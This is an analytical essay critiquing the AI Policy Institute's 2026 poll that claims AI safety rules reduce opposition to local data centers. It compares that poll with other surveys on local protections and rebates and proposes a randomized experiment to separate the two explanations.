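The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10–11, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. It asked "Which approach to data centers and AI regulation would you prefer?" in three questions, each offering two of three policies and "not sure". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

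Under one policy, new data centers "would not be allowed to be built in your community." Another allowed data centers and put no new requirements on AI, so that "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models". The third allowed data centers but placed "guardrails" on AI systems. Voters read that these "could include" standards for safety and security, rules on transparency, measures to prevent extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining.

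Of these, measures to prevent extreme risks are the kind that people who worry about frontier AI want, while retraining would appeal to people who expect to lose their jobs. The question also used the word "could", so respondents had no assurance of getting any of them.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or data center without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 63% to 19% | 49% to 30% | 59% to 14% |
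| Data center with AI rules, or without | 73% to 6% | 72% to 8% | 76% to 6% | 71% to 5% |
| Ban, or data center with AI rules | 38% to 47% | 44% to 44% | 29% to 54% | 41% to 42% |

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists all 1,007 respondents under each question, so the same people made all three choices. This means at least 19% of voters, or a third of those who first chose the ban, stopped choosing it when the alternative included AI rules. Chance could move that figure by only three to five points. But as with Public First's question about different uses, respondents could see what had changed and may have exaggerated how much it mattered.

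### Checking the press release

The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates the result by claiming "majority support" for a data center with AI rules. Support was 47%, a plurality, and its nine-point lead over the ban is barely larger than the margin of error on that lead, about ±8 points.

The release also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a local data center with AI rules. Those figures come from the middle row of the table (the full results give 76% for Republicans, probably because of rounding). That question did not offer a ban as an option. When a ban was an option, Democrats split evenly and only Republicans gave the data center majority support.

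At least 11% of voters (73 + 38 − 100) preferred a data center with AI rules to one without them in one question but rejected it in the other. Among Democrats, at least 16% did both.

The institute describes its research as independent, but advocates use its polls to press for legislation. In the institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network cites "our polling" as a reason "we need AI legislation now". A finding that AI rules make data centers acceptable would help that cause, because it would give politicians who want data centers a reason to support AI rules.

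The institute also wrote the questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that the institute mostly paired each policy with its strongest objection. But the data center questions mentioned no drawback of AI rules, though other questions in the survey mentioned red tape and slower innovation. The data center questions also came last in the published numbering, after 22 questions about AI, some of which raised bioweapons and loss of control. Voters who had just answered those questions probably valued AI rules more than they would have if asked about a data center first.

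The institute also didn't ask about a data center without mentioning regulation. Some of the 57% who wanted a ban may have been objecting to the lack of new rules for AI developers. If so, the 19-point fall overstates how much adding AI rules to an ordinary proposal would reduce support for a ban. The University of Virginia did find 65% opposition that month with a question that didn't mention regulation, but wanting a ban is a stronger position than being opposed, so the two figures don't settle whether the lack of rules raised the 57%.

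### Voters who want both a ban and AI rules

In the last question, voters had to choose between keeping a data center out and having AI rules, even if they wanted both. The 38% who chose the ban may include many strong supporters of AI regulation, and the 47% who chose the rules may include people who care little about AI rules but dislike bans. Neither figure measures the overlap between opposition to data centers and support for AI regulation.

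The institute has the data to measure this overlap. In the same survey, 57% of voters chose the ban over a data center without AI rules, and 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems for safety before release. At least 28% of voters (57 + 71 − 100) therefore did both. That is about half of those who chose the ban, though the true share could be as high as all of them. The published tables break down each answer by party, age, sex, race, education and 2024 vote, but not by answers to the data center questions. Adding that breakdown would show whether people who want to keep data centers out support testing more than others do.

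The institute also asked voters two questions about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety rules. Offering rules thus reduced support for this ban by two thirds, but reduced support for banning local data centers by only one third.

The rules should have won over a larger share of opponents if people opposed local data centers mainly because AI is unregulated. At least 17% of voters (38 − 21) would keep a data center out even with AI rules but preferred not to ban more powerful AI when offered rules. They make up nearly half of the remaining opponents, and worries about water, noise or electricity bills would explain their answers well. The comparison isn't exact, because the rules in the AI question were firmer than those in the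 data center question, and voters may give up a ban on more powerful AI more easily because it is so drastic.

### Groups that worry more about AI

If concern about AI safety caused the 19-point fall, groups that worry more about AI should generally have shown a larger fall. The institute asked whether voters were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks.

| Group | More concerned about AI | Ban, if no AI rules | Ban, if AI rules | Fall |
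|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 51% | 33% | 18 |
| Women | 65% | 62% | 43% | 19 |
| Aged 18–34 | 41% | 49% | 27% | 22 |
| Aged 35–49 | 50% | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Aged 50–64 | 53% | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 65% | 43% | 22 |
| Democrats | 61% | 63% | 44% | 19 |
| Republicans | 52% | 49% | 29% | 20 |
| Independents | 55% | 59% | 41% | 18 |

Women were much more concerned than men, and the oldest voters much more than the youngest, but support for the ban fell by almost the same amount in each group. Among voters who first chose the ban, 45% of the youngest dropped it, compared with 34% of the oldest.

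This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the AI safety explanation. Each fall could be off by five to seven points. The voters most worried about AI may also have kept supporting the ban because they thought the rules were too weak, while moderately worried voters accepted the rules. And as in Texas, group figures may not reflect what individual voters did. The institute could check by comparing concern about AI among voters who stopped supporting the ban and voters who kept supporting it.

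### Local protections without AI rules

Pollsters also use the word "guardrails" for rules unrelated to AI models. In July, Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters (margin of error ±2 points) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% preferred "clear rules" for data centers, while 23% preferred a moratorium. The rules covered transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection against higher electric bills.

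Another question described a proposed data center that would have to disclose its electricity use, pay for the electrical infrastructure it needs and go through a public review. Under those conditions, 58% would let the project go ahead and 24% would stop it.

New Jersey voters gave similar answers in April. Stockton University's *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans* reports that 46% wanted the state to encourage data centers under strict rules on energy use and environmental impact, while 35% wanted it to discourage them entirely. Another 12% favored encouraging them with fewer regulations. Stockton Polling Institute's *AI and Data Centers* reports a sample of 642 registered voters.

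| Condition attached | Accept | Reject | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety rules (US, June) | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Strict energy and environmental rules (New Jersey, April) | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Energy disclosure, infrastructure costs and public review (US, July) | 58% | 24% | 18% |

Conditions without AI rules did about as well in New Jersey as AI rules did nationally, and better in the Morning Consult poll. The questions differed, so these results don't prove that local protections persuade more people. The New Jersey question was about the state's overall approach, and of the two national polls, only the AI Policy Institute's placed the data center in the respondent's community, which usually lowers support. Still, none of these results suggests that AI rules are unusually persuasive.

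A slide in ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) says that 71% of voters want "stronger rules or limits on construction". That figure adds the 42% who thought data centers beneficial but wanted energy disclosure and stronger protection for residents to the 29% who thought communities should limit construction. ARI could equally have added the 42% to the 14% who wanted communities to support construction, and reported that 56% thought data centers beneficial. Neither total measures support for rules on AI models, though a reader could easily mistake ARI's results for support for AI regulation.

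In *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, an October Semafor article about another poll on conditions for local data centers, Chalfant (2026) writes that AI companies can soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. Those commitments give people who want a moratorium to slow AI no reason to change their position, so the supporters who softened probably had other motives.

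Other polls, with different sponsors and conditions, had similar results. Fernandez (2026), in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*, reports that three quarters of respondents would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. Global Strategy Group, polling for Climate Power, found voters receptive to local data centers that run on clean energy. In a Virginia poll reported by the Augusta Free Press, 65% opposed a large data center in their community, but 54% said they would be "more likely" to support one that had to protect water and land and use clean energy. At least 19% of respondents (65 + 54 − 100) gave both answers. However, a firm opponent could be "more likely" to support a project and still vote against it.

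Politicians have also taken up the idea. In *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*, Brown (2026) concludes from a survey of 800 likely voters that Texans want "guardrails, not a ban", and calls Governor Abbott's plan the strongest consensus in the poll. The protections Brown lists concern costs, water and community character.

Some conditions seem to appeal to people more than others. In message tests by the Rainey Center, 42% of voters became more supportive after hearing about electricity grid upgrades and about 9% became less supportive, for a net shift of +33. The shift was +28 for community benefits such as local jobs and +22 for technology companies' pledge to cover their power costs. Voters therefore pay some attention to what they are offered, and AI safety rules might have an appeal of their own. The Rainey Center also found that arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation worked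 better than an argument about competition with China, which suggests that voters care most about benefits that affect them directly.

### Payments and community investments

The tax rebate in the University of Virginia's June survey has even less to do with AI. About 18% of respondents already supported a local data center, and the median price among the rest was $10,000. If that median includes people who refused any amount, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the other 82%, bringing support to about 59%. That is higher than the 47% the AI Policy Institute found with AI rules, although it is easy to accept a hypothetical rebate.

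The price rose with household income. The median was $10,000 for people in households earning less than $75,000 a year, $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. We would expect this if people were weighing a payment against a burden, since $10,000 means less to a rich household.

Resistance was much higher in Heatmap's October poll, where a majority refused any payment. The Virginia question described a technology company "willing to negotiate terms with the local residents", which may have made naming a price feel more normal. The university estimates that rebates of even $10,000 each would cost $240 million in a median-sized county.

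The university's researchers have also run an experiment to find out which kinds of community investment people would prefer from a developer. The UVA National Security Institute describes it as a randomized survey with four conditions. It measured opinions before and after each group read its material, which is a better design than asking everyone to compare several policies in a row. Answering twice may affect people's answers, but it should affect all the groups about equally, so a bigger change in one group can be attributed to what that group read. Adding a group that read about AI safety rules would have allowed a direct comparison between those rules and local investments.

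Surveys also ask people to assume the conditions will be met. Participants in research for Third Way's *What's in It for Me* did not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests, and Cole found similar distrust behind opposition to data centers. Real promises would therefore probably win over fewer people than hypothetical ones. This drop in support may be larger for AI rules than for payments, because residents can check whether a rebate has arrived but not whether a company has tested its model properly.

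### An experiment with both kinds of rules

A survey experiment could test whether people respond to AI safety rules out of concern about AI or because they like conditions of any kind. The pollster would randomly divide respondents into four groups and ask whether they supported or opposed the same proposed data center in their community. The first group's description would include no conditions, the second's AI safety rules, the third's local protections such as lower bills and limits on water use, and the fourth's both. The two sets of rules should be equally long and equally definite, and the AI rules should leave out job retraining.

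The table shows hypothetical levels of opposition under different explanations.

| Explanation | No conditions | AI rules | Local protections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuadable opponents want AI rules | 60% | 41% | 58% | 39% |
| Most want local protections | 60% | 58% | 41% | 39% |
| Either condition will reassure them | 60% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Some want AI rules and others want local protections | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

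The AI Policy Institute's 19-point fall fits the first and third rows equally well, because the institute never tested local protections.

A fifth group could read about a rule that gives residents almost nothing, such as a requirement to publish the building's floor area. If opposition fell in that group too, some people would be reacting to having a rule at all, whatever it required.

The pollster should also ask respondents, about a week earlier, whether the government should require safety tests before companies release their most capable AI models. If AI rules reduced opposition mainly among people who wanted such tests, the likely reason would be concern about AI. If the rules reduced opposition just as much among people who didn't want tests, the reason would probably be the reassuring tone. The earlier answers would also show how support for testing overlaps with opposition to a data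 center among respondents who read about no conditions.

With 1,000 people per group and weights as unequal as the AI Policy Institute's, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ±6 points. That is small enough to detect a 19-point effect and to tell the first three rows apart. The fourth row would be harder to distinguish from the third, because that requires testing whether the two effects add together, with a margin of about ±8 points.

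None of these versions would show what people would give up for AI rules. The conjoint method in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* could, by varying AI rules and electricity prices together. If respondents accepted a data center that had AI rules and raised their bills by $10 a month, but rejected the same data center without the rules, that would show they were willing to pay for the rules.
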